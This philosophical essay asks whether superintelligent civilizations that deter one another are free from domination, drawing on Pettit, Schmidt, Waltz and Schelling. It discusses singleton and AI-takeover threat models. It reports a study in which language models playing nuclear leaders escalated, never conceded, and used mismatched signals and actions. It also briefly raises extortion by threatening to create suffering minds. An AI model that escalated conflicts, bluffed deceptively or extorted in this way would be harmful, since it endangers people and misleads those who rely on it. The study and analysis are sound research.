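# Balance of power among rival civilizations: freedom from domination or mutual deterrence

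## The question and the ideas it rests on

A balance of power is a distribution of capabilities and alliances in which no member can overpower all the others. Scholars of international relations use the term mainly for states, but it fits any group of armed, independent powers, including civilizations that might one day divide the reachable universe among them. Such a balance can keep the peace, but political philosophers question whether a people is free if its peace depends on a stronger neighbour leaving it alone.

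Suppose that three civilizations divide all the resources within reach, with A holding 40% and B and C holding 30% each. All three are governed by superintelligent systems, artificial minds far more capable than any human. A wants to fill the universe with as many minds as it can support, B wants to leave most of it untouched, and C wants to turn it into machinery for mathematics. If fighting strength is roughly proportional to resources, A is stronger than either B or C but weaker than the two together. None of them is attacking another. Are they free from domination, or does only fear of one another stop them from attacking?

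B's ships come and go and A's fleets stay at home, but this would look the same whether A held back out of goodwill, out of fear of what B and C could do in return, or because some arrangement left it unable to attack. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at what each civilization could do to the others and what would stop it.

### The kindly master

The standard example for this problem in republican political theory, which is named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, is a slave with a kind master. The law lets the master whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he is good-natured and almost never does. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the modern theory, told Persuasion a version in which the master is also gullible, so the slave can outwit him and do nearly anything he wants. The Romans still counted this man unfree because he had a master,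 a *dominus*, and they called his condition *dominatio*.

A more familiar view defines freedom as non-interference, so people are free to the extent that others leave their choices alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes some awkward results of this view. It implies that a kind master's slaves are freer than a cruel master's, although both groups live under the same law. It also implies that a slave becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. The slaves in both cases are better off, but it is harder to believe that they are freer, since their masters could withdraw the better treatment at any time. Frederick Douglass, himself a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

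The same reasoning about persons also applies to peoples. An empire may deny a colony all political rights but, through indifference, hardly govern it. Joseph Priestley thought in 1769 that the lightly governed American colonies were still in servitude, because whoever could compel the colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds his definitions from single choices. Suppose B can settle a galaxy, leave it empty or sell its claim. A interferes with that choice if it intentionally removes an option (by blockading the galaxy), replaces one (by attaching a penalty to settlement) or misrepresents one (by giving B false surveys), or if it credibly threatens to do any of these things. A's power over B here means its capacity to interfere. On the standard republican view, B is dominated if it is subject to such a power that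 A can use at will, whether or not A ever does. Non-domination, the republican conception of freedom, is the absence of any agent in that position. On Pettit's account, A has the power to interfere only if it knows that it has the means, but B need not know. If A has secretly built a weapon that could disable B's defences, B is already unfree, even if it feels safe.

Much depends on what "at will" means. Older texts use the word "arbitrary" for power exercised at will; Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", with the same meaning. Republicans disagree about what counts as control. Some say that power is controlled when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it and would continue to do so if circumstances changed. Others say that the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or through someone else. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob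 the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he does so on her instructions.

Neither account makes clear whether A's power is under control if only B's ability to retaliate restrains it. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, insists that nobody is free unless others would be penalized for interfering, which sounds very much like deterrence. Yet he rejects equal power between states as insufficient for freedom. There is a separate dispute over whether equals who can punish each other also dominate each other.

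One objection, which may go back to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is only an obscure term for secure non-interference. On this view, if A will almost certainly never attack B, B has nothing left to complain about. Pettit replies that interference can be made unlikely by improving the master's character or by reducing his power, but only reducing his power makes him less of a master. This reply is convincing about slavery, but less so where a disposition is very hard to change, as a superintelligent system's goals might be. A republican has to say that B is unfree even beside a neighbour whose gentleness is as reliable as a physical barrier. I think Pettit would accept this, since on his view B has less reason to worry when A is unlikely to use its power, but A's having that power is still a separate reason for worry.

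Niko Kolodny, a recent critic whom Pettit answers at length, objects that if it is enough for domination that others could interfere, then domination is everywhere, since any number of agents could in principle band together against anyone. Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent that is able to interfere from the possibility that such an agent might come into being. If nothing checks A's capacity to interfere with B, A already dominates B. A and C together hold seven tenths of everything and could presumably crush B, but as long as they have no common plan, and neither knows that the other would back it, B faces only a risk of domination from the two together, though it has to arm against the coalition either way.

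Pettit seriously objects only to power over the basic liberties, by which he means the choices that are important for flourishing in a given society and that everyone can enjoy at the same time. Attacking a neighbour cannot be a basic liberty, so a threat that deters B from attacking A interferes with B's choice but not with its basic liberties. Running its own settlements is presumably a basic liberty for B. It is much less clear whether putting an unclaimed galaxy beyond everyone's use is one too. The theory is hard to apply here because legislatures and courts specify the basic liberties within a state, and A, B and C have neither.

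Pettit's test of adequate security is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The protection need not be absolute, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism may supply part of it. B would pass if it could refuse A something in a negotiation without good reason to fear what A might do next. Pettit also assumes that dominating a group matters because of how it affects the group's members, so "B's freedom" is shorthand for the freedom of B's inhabitants. They could also lack freedom if B's own government tyrannized them.

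### Powers with nothing above them

Unlike citizens of a state, A, B and C have no court to appeal to. They live in anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above the powers and does not imply disorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes the result as a self-help system, in which each power is responsible for its own survival and tries to deter attack by building up its strength or finding allies.

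Realists trace this picture back to Thucydides. In his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos, a small island, that justice comes into human discussions only when both sides are "under equal compulsion", and that otherwise the stronger side gets what it can. The encyclopedia takes the phrase to mean subjection to a common law, but it would also fit two cities strong enough to hurt each other. It matters a good deal whether these two conditions are equally good for the people who live under them. Hobbes later observed that a state of war requires only a standing disposition to fight, so A, B and C could be at war in his sense for a million years without any fighting.

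Realists therefore expect the three to restrain themselves as long as they would gain nothing by attacking. But none can relax, because under anarchy nothing guarantees that a friendly power will stay friendly, as Kenneth Waltz argues in *The Relevance of Realism* in The Wilson Quarterly. Realists disagree about how much power a state will seek. According to a 2018 lecture at MIT, defensive realists think a state will stop once it has enough security, while offensive realists think it will want as much power as possible. The same lecture ranks orders with several great powers as the least stable kind, because a balance among several is difficult to maintain and miscommunication is a danger. That ranking is based on human states. Superintelligent systems might misread each other less often, or they might find openings for attack that human generals would miss.

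Republicans expect that, in a balance of power among civilizations without institutions to control power, the weaker will live at the mercy of the stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where no law governs relations between people, they are governed by the whim of whoever is stronger at the moment. Wood extends this to states, arguing that a large country dominates its small neighbour even if it is benevolent, because only its own will keeps it benevolent. Some republicans look to a mixed constitution as a remedy, in which distinct groups share power so that none can rule alone.

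Realists and republicans could agree on every fact about A, B and C and still judge the order differently. A realist thinks a balance that holds is all one can reasonably ask for, but a republican could find that, even if it held forever, B had depended on A's permission the whole time.

### One power or several

A multipolar order is a world with several leading powers. Its opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

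A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would all be singletons. A world in which every agent followed the same self-enforcing moral code would also be one, if the code coordinated them closely enough. So if A, B and C bound themselves to common rules to end their mutual fear, and the rules were self-enforcing and strict enough, the three would become a singleton with three parts instead of a multipolar order.

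Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks a good one could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war, and a race to colonize space that used up resources everyone might have shared. His main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, because there are no other states to counter the decline. When one state among many stagnates or turns cruel, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to a better example in a neighbouring state.

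Because of such worries, people propose a balance of power as the alternative to rule by one power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a version of this argument about artificial superintelligences. If each new system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single system that defeats all the others has the same chance of being a friendly ruler. If many systems survive, about a tenth will be friendly, so humanity will have advocates and perhaps a place in a coalition. They tentatively conclude that several powers would be safer for humanity than one, but they concede that persistent conflict among them could make humans its civilian casualties.

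Their thought experiment leaves open what the friendly tenth could do. If the other nine tenths can overrun it whenever they choose, humanity's advocates are in the position of the well-treated slave and can protect people only as long as the majority allows. If something reliably prevents that, the argument is much stronger. The comparison between one power and several therefore depends on what restrains the several powers, not only on their number.

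Nor will several powers necessarily survive to form a balance. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first system to become powerful attacks the second as soon as it can, and a single power results whenever

AT < LT + DT,

where AT is the time needed to prepare an attack, DT the time needed to prepare a defence, and LT the time by which the second system lags behind the first. With an average lag of 60 units of time, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, the model makes a single power nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes an attacker that wants to disempower everyone else. A, B and C are civilizations that have already come through this stage.

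How good their order is as an alternative to a singleton depends on which reading is right. On the realist reading, B has traded the risk of one bad ruler for a peace that lasts as long as the expected losses from attacking outweigh the gains. That trade is worth making if war is unlikely enough or the ruler is likely to be bad enough. On the republican reading, B may have avoided a single ruler but still live under the uncontrolled power of a stronger neighbour. Wood concludes that states can secure their freedom only under a global state, with equal rights for its members and a protected right to contest its decisions. If that state could also put down every challenge to its supremacy, it would be a singleton.

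## Restraint by threat of retaliation

With no global state above them, A, B and C have to restrain one another, and the most familiar way to do so is to threaten revenge. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more from retaliation than it would gain. It differs from denial, which makes the attack itself fail. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) explains that a state relying on denial warns attackers that they will wreck themselves on its defences, while a state relying on deterrence admits that it is defenceless but promises a punishment that will leave them worse off. If B has only a deterrent force, A can still destroy B's settlements whenever it likes, and B has changed only what A expects to happen afterwards.

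In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explains why a weaker power can deter a stronger one. When two armies contest a piece of land, their strengths cancel out, and they cannot both win. The power to hurt does not cancel out, because one side's suffering does nothing to reduce the other's. The weaker power would probably lose a long war but could still do the stronger one terrible harm. Schelling adds that this power works best when nobody uses it. Denmark, for example, submitted under the threat of violence and came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards.

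### What a threat needs

The first condition is that B can still retaliate after A has struck. Waltz sets three requirements for a deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority. He thinks even poor states can meet them, because an attacker has to find every weapon and know that it has done so. In 1962 the American air force promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. A small power might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies, and let others guess that it has more.

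B could also hide weapons by scattering them through the empty space between galaxies. But Waltz's confidence that weapons are easy to hide comes from experience with human intelligence services, and a superintelligent A might be much better at searching.

B must also be willing to retaliate, or A must at least think it might be. Once A has destroyed B's settlements, retaliation will not bring them back and could provoke A to destroy more. Waltz raises this objection and replies that an attacker cannot safely bet on its victim being so reasonable. He also thinks that a country usually cares more about keeping its own territory than an invader cares about gaining it. B could also remove its own freedom to hold back, for instance by building a machine that retaliates automatically. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls his early idea that "the power to constrain an adversary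 may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Finally, A must know which actions would bring punishment and believe that it will be spared if it avoids them. Schelling stresses that this assurance matters as much as the threat, since someone who expects to be killed either way has no reason to comply. Communicating both could be difficult for civilizations spread over large distances, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours. A and B would therefore have to agree on what counts as an attack long before any crisis.

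### The rival's calculation

Suppose that A gains G from an attack that goes unpunished and loses L, on balance, from one that B punishes. Let r be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will retaliate. If we count continued peace as zero, the attack is worth (1 − r)G − rL to A. This is negative, and the threat therefore deters A, when

r > G/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1, so a little more than one chance in ten of retaliation is enough. If G is 90 and L is 10, the threshold is 0.9, so B has to make retaliation nearly certain.

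The probability r is the product of several others. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that enough of B's weapons would survive, an 80% chance that B would then identify the attacker, and a 50% chance that B would then retaliate, r is 0.2. That is twice what B needs in the first case and far too little in the second. Identification matters more with three powers than with two, because B might find a galaxy ruined without knowing whether A or C was responsible. A mistake would punish an innocent power and leave the attacker unpunished.

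Waltz makes the same kind of argument in words. He holds that retaliation need not be certain to deter an attack, because with nuclear weapons the attacker risks losing everything. If the gain G is 10 and the loss L is 9,990, a chance of retaliation just above one in a thousand is enough. He therefore thinks that a few Chinese missiles of doubtful accuracy could deter the Soviet Union in the 1970s. He asks what objective could be worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and possibly Moscow.

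However, A may expect to lose S by holding back, perhaps because it believes that B is about to strike first. The threshold then rises to (G + S)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 90 and S at 50, it is 0.6. With S at 90, even certain retaliation does not deter A. Fear of a rival's future growth, the usual motive for preventive war, can have the same effect. Waltz expects other states to keep S low because none will want to make a nuclear power desperate. This is sensible, but it assumes that they can tell when a nuclear power is desperate.

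### Threats against unfamiliar values

G and L measure what A cares about, so B cannot calculate the threshold by counting weapons. Schelling says that anyone who wants to exploit the power to hurt must know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. Human governments mostly treasure the same things, namely their cities, their people and their own hold on power, but A, B and C each treasure something different. A would hate to lose its settlements because they hold the minds it wants to create. B might not care much about losing its cities but would care a great deal if someone strip-mined the galaxies it wants to leave untouched. If C values getting theorems proved, it may hardly mind losing a machine that has already proved them.

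Differences in values also affect each power's will to retaliate. B's most effective threat against A might be to burn A's galaxies, but if B prizes untouched nature, it may be reluctant to burn anything. Knowing this, A would lower its estimate of r.

Attitudes to risk may matter even more. Suppose that A could seize all of B's 30% if B did not retaliate, but would lose its own 40% if B did. If A values every galaxy equally, G is 30 and L is 40, so A expects to gain by attacking if the probability of retaliation is below about 0.43. Few human governments would accept even a 1% chance of losing their whole country to gain another. Waltz's case for nuclear peace ultimately rests on this aversion to catastrophic risk, and he says that rulers need not be rational for it to work. A civilization that wants as many minds as possible, and thinks twice as many exactly twice as good, lacks this aversion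 and would attack at odds that a human ruler would consider far too dangerous.

Waltz's other safeguard is that rulers depend on people who can refuse to obey. He thinks fear of mass destruction would have restrained Hitler in 1939. He grants that Hitler would have fired nuclear weapons in 1945 if he had had them, but notes that when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare that year, nobody responded. A single superintelligent system might not depend on subordinates who could refuse its orders.

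Threats of retaliation cannot restrain a danger that has nothing to lose. Schelling compares deterrence to a driver who claims the right of way by risking a collision, and remarks that this will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, if C had released self-copying probes that turn matter into computers, and could not recall them, B's threats against C would not slow the probes.

### How deterrence fails

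A threat can go wrong even between powers that understand each other fairly well. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who model the Cuban missile crisis, argue that a power should threaten no more than necessary. Nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, but a threat may fail, or someone may carry it out by accident. In their model, the crisis came very close to the brink. An automatic system of retaliation increases the risk of accident. It could raise r almost to 1, but a faulty sensor could then start the war that the system exists to prevent.

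Misperception can cause a war even if no equipment fails. If B thinks that A's threshold is 0.1 and arranges for r to be 0.2, B will believe it is safe, but if A's threshold is really 0.9, r is far too low to deter A. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders can never be sure exactly what their counterparts think or feel, and that people differ in their tolerance of risk, self-control and resilience. Superintelligent powers may be better at modelling one another, but they will also have more varied minds to model and will probably be better at deception.

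Human states often doubt one another's resolve. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats but change their minds when the time comes. Nobody imagined that Churchill had calculated whether fighting on the beaches was worth it before he said the British would do so, whereas going to war over Poland was a policy that could change. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling says that he never heard anyone doubt that American troops would defend California, but he did hear Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

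B can get around such doubts by letting a crisis become dangerous enough that a disastrous war might break out even if B would not choose one. Neither side fully controls this risk, and Schelling called the strategy "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects that it really does leave the matter to chance. The strategy also assumes a strong possibility of accidental war, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, points out, and this creates a particular difficulty for very capable powers. If A knew that B had perfect control of its forces, it would see B's dangerous manoeuvres as bluff. B would then have to make its forces less reliable on purpose or pretend to be reckless. Pretending is risky, because if A believes B is mad, it may decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

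### Threats that extort

B could also use its ability to punish an attack to make demands. Schelling treats deterrence and blackmail as two uses of the power to hurt. He cites the Persians, who told their envoys to promise some Ionian cities good treatment if they abandoned their allies and to threaten them with slavery if they refused.

Suppose that A tells B to hand over a galaxy, which B values at D, or suffer a harm of H. B does better by giving in if the probability that A will carry out the threat exceeds D/H. If D is 5 and H is 90, a probability of 6% is enough. Deterrence looks easy because a small chance of enormous harm is enough to restrain a rival, but extortion looks easy for the same reason.

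Waltz does not expect much nuclear blackmail. He thinks it can work when only one side has the weapons, as when Truman's threats may have got Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946, or when a state has already suffered heavy losses in a war, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. Otherwise the threat is not credible, because carrying it out would endanger the blackmailer. He says no Arab state could credibly threaten to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank.

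This argument is persuasive for large demands on things that plainly belong to someone, but less so for small demands. If B would not start a war over one galaxy, A could demand one, and later another. B's best response is to refuse the first demand because giving in would not end the demands, but A has to believe that B will stand by the refusal. The argument is weaker still for disputed claims. Waltz admits that "where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run". B's claim to a galaxy that it wants to leave empty is very shadowy, since nobody lives there and nothing in it marks it as B's.

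An extorter also has a reason to look for the threat that would hurt the victim most while using the fewest resources. If A cares how its minds fare as well as how many there are, that threat may be to create minds and make them suffer. Even if victims usually gave in, the results could be horrifying when one refused and the extorter carried out the threat.

If A extorts galaxies from B without firing a weapon, it has still interfered with B in Pettit's sense. Deterrence can therefore prevent war while the weaker party still has to obey the stronger one.

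### AI systems in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how current AI systems handle threats of this kind. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play two at a time as the leaders of nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

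Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It chose the action from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its opponent's choice. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

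At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the response. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser strike or threat by GPT-5.2.

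Several of the failures described above appeared in the games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, which learned that they could escalate against it safely, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. In the condition above, a deadline that makes defeat certain raises S. Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, but won only a third of its games. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, but believing each other's threats did not make them cautious. Their game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

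These results are weak evidence about how often deterrence fails. The rules gave territory to whichever side took the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The rules therefore rewarded escalation, and the penalty for provoking retaliation was often small. Every game also began in a crisis with one side already cast as the aggressor, so the study could not measure how many attacks deterrence stops before a crisis begins. Payne notes that 21 games are too few to firmly establish all his findings, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from other features of the scenarios that had them.

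According to Payne, earlier studies had similar findings. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them.

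None of this shows how superintelligent powers would behave. The models were playing human leaders with scripted biographies and worries, and had learned about nuclear strategy from human writing. They had nothing of their own to lose, so the games cannot show what G and L would be for a civilization with its own goals. The models also could not inspect each other's workings or bind themselves to a course of action, and there was never a third power. The most useful result for A, B and C is the narrower one that knowing how much each player had was not enough to predict whether they would fight. In the same alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a game that lasted 16 turns.

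### A small risk over a long time

Civilizations that divide the universe may need deterrence to work for millions of years, rather than the decades that humans need. Waltz later debated the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks that the spread of nuclear weapons makes a disaster more likely through accident, miscalculation or the biases of military organizations. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls their debate an unfair fight, because a single disaster would be enough to prove Sagan right and Waltz wrong.

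If deterrence has a probability p of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance that peace lasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, peace has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in ten million. A failure need not destroy everyone, but even a limited war could end the balance of power if it left one side able to conquer the others.

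The odds of a lasting peace are better if we do not know the yearly risk. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.00001%. The average is about 0.05%, and if that were the constant risk, peace would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the true chance is about 50%, because if the lower figure is right, peace will almost certainly last that long. A long peace would also be evidence that the risk had been low, though it would not rule out luck.

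The risk could also fall with time. Peace then has some chance of lasting forever only if the risk falls fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total over the whole future. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total is 0.2 and peace has about an 82% chance of lasting forever. A slower decline may only postpone the breakdown. If the yearly risk were 0.1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, peace would have a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years but no chance of lasting forever.

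A fast decline would require the powers to learn from false alarms and permanently remove their causes, and new weapons would have to stop creating new kinds of accident. Each power's retaliatory force would have to remain safe enough from attack that the power never needed to fire on a warning. The powers' goals could not drift towards values that make attack more attractive. Superintelligent systems might manage the engineering better than we do, but their rivals would be improving too, and a better way of finding hidden weapons could undo centuries of progress.

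*Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, an article in *International Relations*, argues that fear of nuclear destruction cannot be a permanent basis for order and that armed powers have to build trust. Trust could reduce the risk of misreading an accident as an attack, and it could lower S by convincing each power that the others do not plan to strike first. A and B would find it harder to build trust than two human states that want roughly the same things, because A would still prefer B's galaxies to be full of minds. If they succeeded, the yearly risk might keep falling, but peace would then depend less and less on the threat of retaliation.

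## Whether equals who deter each other also dominate each other

Suppose deterrence between A and B never fails, and A leaves B alone for a million years. B's ability to hit back may have controlled A's power, or it may only have given A a reason not to use that power.

If A is also stronger than B, B can object both to its own weakness and to A's ability to ruin it, and the two complaints are hard to separate. So suppose A gives B an eighth of its resources, leaving each with 35%, and ignore C, which has the other 30%, for now. If A and B are both free even though each can ruin the other, a balance of power can secure freedom without a common government. Otherwise, B is still not free, despite being as strong as A.

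### Reciprocal power and constitutional provision

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit describes two ways of protecting people who live at someone else's mercy. The first, reciprocal power, gives them comparable means to defend themselves or to punish interference. The second, constitutional provision, sets up a common authority that takes away everyone's power to interfere at will and punishes those who interfere. Something must control that authority too, or it will dominate people in turn.

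Reciprocal power would end domination if everyone could fend off every attack, since nobody could then interfere with anyone. Pettit thinks this is rarely possible. People can usually get only the means to punish interference, so he ranks the strategy lower. Punishment is itself interference, and the victim decides whether to punish and how harshly. If A attacks, B might burn one of A's galaxies or all of them. The inhabitants, most of whom had no part in the attack, would depend on B's sense of proportion.

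Since attacking a neighbour is not a basic liberty, A cannot object to B's threat to retaliate, but it can object to the weapons behind that threat. A missile that can answer an attack can usually start one as well, so the missiles that protect B also put A at B's mercy. A would not be at B's mercy if B's weapons could fire only in response to an attack and B could not change their targets, because A alone would then decide whether they ever fired. But if all of A's weapons were also of this kind, neither side could start a war, so there would be no attack for either side's weapons to answer.

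Courts punish people too, and prison interferes with a thief at least as much as a beating from his victim would. For a republican, the difference lies in who controls the punishment. A judge acts under laws that citizens can contest and change, while B answers to nobody. Pettit now thinks law is both necessary and sufficient for ending domination among citizens, and he compares it to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. Where there is no law, he expects domination to be rife because some people will have an "asymmetric power of interference" over others. That covers the strong and the weak, but it doesn't settle whether two equally strong people dominate each other.

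### Control before, during and after an attack

According to MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* (2024), most political philosophers used to think that equals could not dominate each other. Some included unequal power in the definition of domination, while others thought it followed from the definition. The latter reasoned that if B can do to A whatever A can do to B, then B can keep A in check by threatening to retaliate.

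Andreas Schmidt challenged this in a 2018 paper, *Domination without Inequality?* In his Wild West case, everyone in town is a superb shot, and whoever fires first is almost certain to kill. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law allows the killer to be prosecuted. The townspeople have exactly equal power, but each can kill any other with impunity. Their equality gives them no control over one another, because someone who has been killed cannot retaliate.

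Schmidt distinguishes three kinds of control over interference to explain what equals who deter each other lack. If A might interfere with B, preventive control lets B stop A from starting, abortive control lets B halt interference already under way, and responsive control lets B act only afterwards, for instance by punishing A. In the Wild West, the only way to stop a neighbour from shooting is to shoot him first.

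Schmidt regards control as weak if using it means losing a lot. If B could stop A from seizing a galaxy only by burning ten of its own, A could expect B to tolerate a lot of interference. He also regards purely responsive control as weak, because B can act only after A has chosen to interfere. This matters less where B can recover what it lost. If A steals ore and B can force A to return it, B ends up roughly where it started, but B cannot recover dead inhabitants or a galaxy whose whole value lay in being untouched.

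In two further cases, Symmetrical Destruction and MAD, both parties face the threat of destruction. MAD is short for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could suffer a first strike and still destroy the other. This resembles the position of A and B much more than the Wild West does, since a gunslinger loses nothing by committing murder, while A might lose everything by attacking. But B's control over A has both weaknesses Schmidt describes. B can use it only after the attack, and if B does use it, B may lose whatever survived the first strike.

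Schmidt concludes that equals can dominate each other. In what he calls mutual domination, each depends on the other's will for its basic freedoms. On this view, B is like the slave of a kindly master, except that the master also depends on B's will in the same way.

Someone who favours reciprocal power can reply that MAD does provide some control. *Domination* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Christopher McCammon in 2025) cites Pettit's view that domination persists unless external checks remove the option of interfering, replace it or put it out of the powerful party's mind. A penalty replaces an option, so if B can retaliate, A can no longer destroy B's settlements and keep its own. It can only destroy them and probably lose its own. B's arsenal has this effect however kind or unkind A is.

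This reply is right, but B is protected only under some of the preferences A might have. Republicans require freedom to be robust, so B must be protected even when A would very much like to interfere. B's threat deters A only while the probability of retaliation exceeds G/(G + L), where G is A's gain and L is A's loss. If that probability is 0.2 and L is 90, A attacks once B's galaxies are worth more than 22.5 to it. If G stays at 10 but A begins to care less about its own losses, B is safe only while L stays above 40.

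B can widen the range by making retaliation more certain. At a probability of 0.9, with L still at 90, A would have to value B's galaxies at more than 810 to attack. Deterrence can therefore greatly reduce domination, and it's misleading to treat MAD and the Wild West as equally bad. But a deterrent protects B only while A's desires stay within certain limits, unlike a good enough lock, which keeps a burglar out however much he wants to get in.

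Schmidt also argues that equals are still under pressure to placate one another. Republicans have always disliked the flattery that slaves owe their masters. In the Wild West, everyone has a reason to flatter everyone else, since any of them might take offence and shoot. Even though the flattery is mutual, no one is free to speak his mind.

Two civilizations with equal power to make demands can also both end up worse off. Suppose A threatens B into letting A settle a galaxy that B values at 5 when empty, while B threatens A into clearing a galaxy that A values at 5 when full. If each gains only 3 from getting its way in the other's galaxy, each has a net loss of 2. The demands don't cancel out because A and B value different things.

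Schmidt proposes reducing power instead of equalizing it. He has gun control in mind, as his subtitle indicates. When only some people have guns, reciprocal power would mean arming the others. Schmidt would rather disarm everyone, because arming everyone ends the inequality by giving each person the power to kill all the rest.

Disarmament is harder for A and B than for a town, where a sheriff can collect everyone's guns, because they would have to disarm without an enforcer. If each can destroy the other ten times over, scrapping half of their weapons would change nothing important. Disarmament begins to free them only when neither has enough left to do the other serious harm. Before they reach that point, their forces may become too small to survive a first strike, and a side that hid a few missiles could gain a decisive advantage.

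### The case for requiring an imbalance

The opposing view is that domination requires a stronger and a weaker party. In 2010, the republican theorist Frank Lovett held that A dominates B only if B cannot easily leave the relationship, A has more power within it, and no effective public rules constrain that power. Under this account, if A and B are equal, neither dominates the other, however dangerous they are. But in 2022 Lovett dropped the requirement that A have more power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmidt's arguments changed his mind.

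Lovett now thinks that any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might help reduce domination. B's declared policy of retaliation looks like such a constraint, and A can plan around it. But B can revise the policy at any time, so it is a much less reliable constraint than a rule that neither can change alone.

MacRae defends the requirement that Lovett abandoned. He argues that anyone who accepts Schmidt's position must give up so much of what philosophers usually say about domination that they will be talking about a different concept, though he does not claim that the position is incoherent.

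Domination is supposed to deny people equal status. Philosophers describe it as subordination, servitude or mastery, and say its victims cannot stand tall and look others in the eye. None of this seems to fit the Wild West, where gunslingers have equal standing and none is another's servant. MacRae lists the pressure to ingratiate oneself among the features of domination that Schmidt would have to give up, but Schmidt thinks this one survives.

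Pettit's test of whether people can look others in the eye is more complicated than MacRae suggests, because it concerns fear as well as rank. Two gunslingers are equals, but each has good reason to fear the other. Pettit also requires that people's security be adequate as well as equal, and in the Wild West everyone has equal security but almost none. He quotes Cicero's remark that liberty "isn't liberty at all" unless it is equal throughout, but equality alone cannot be enough, or people could become free by being equally exposed to murder.

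MacRae's second point is that inferior status is central to what is wrong in the examples that made the theory attractive, such as the kindly master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society and the benevolent despot. If domination can occur without inferior status, the theory no longer identifies the wrong that people recognize in these cases.

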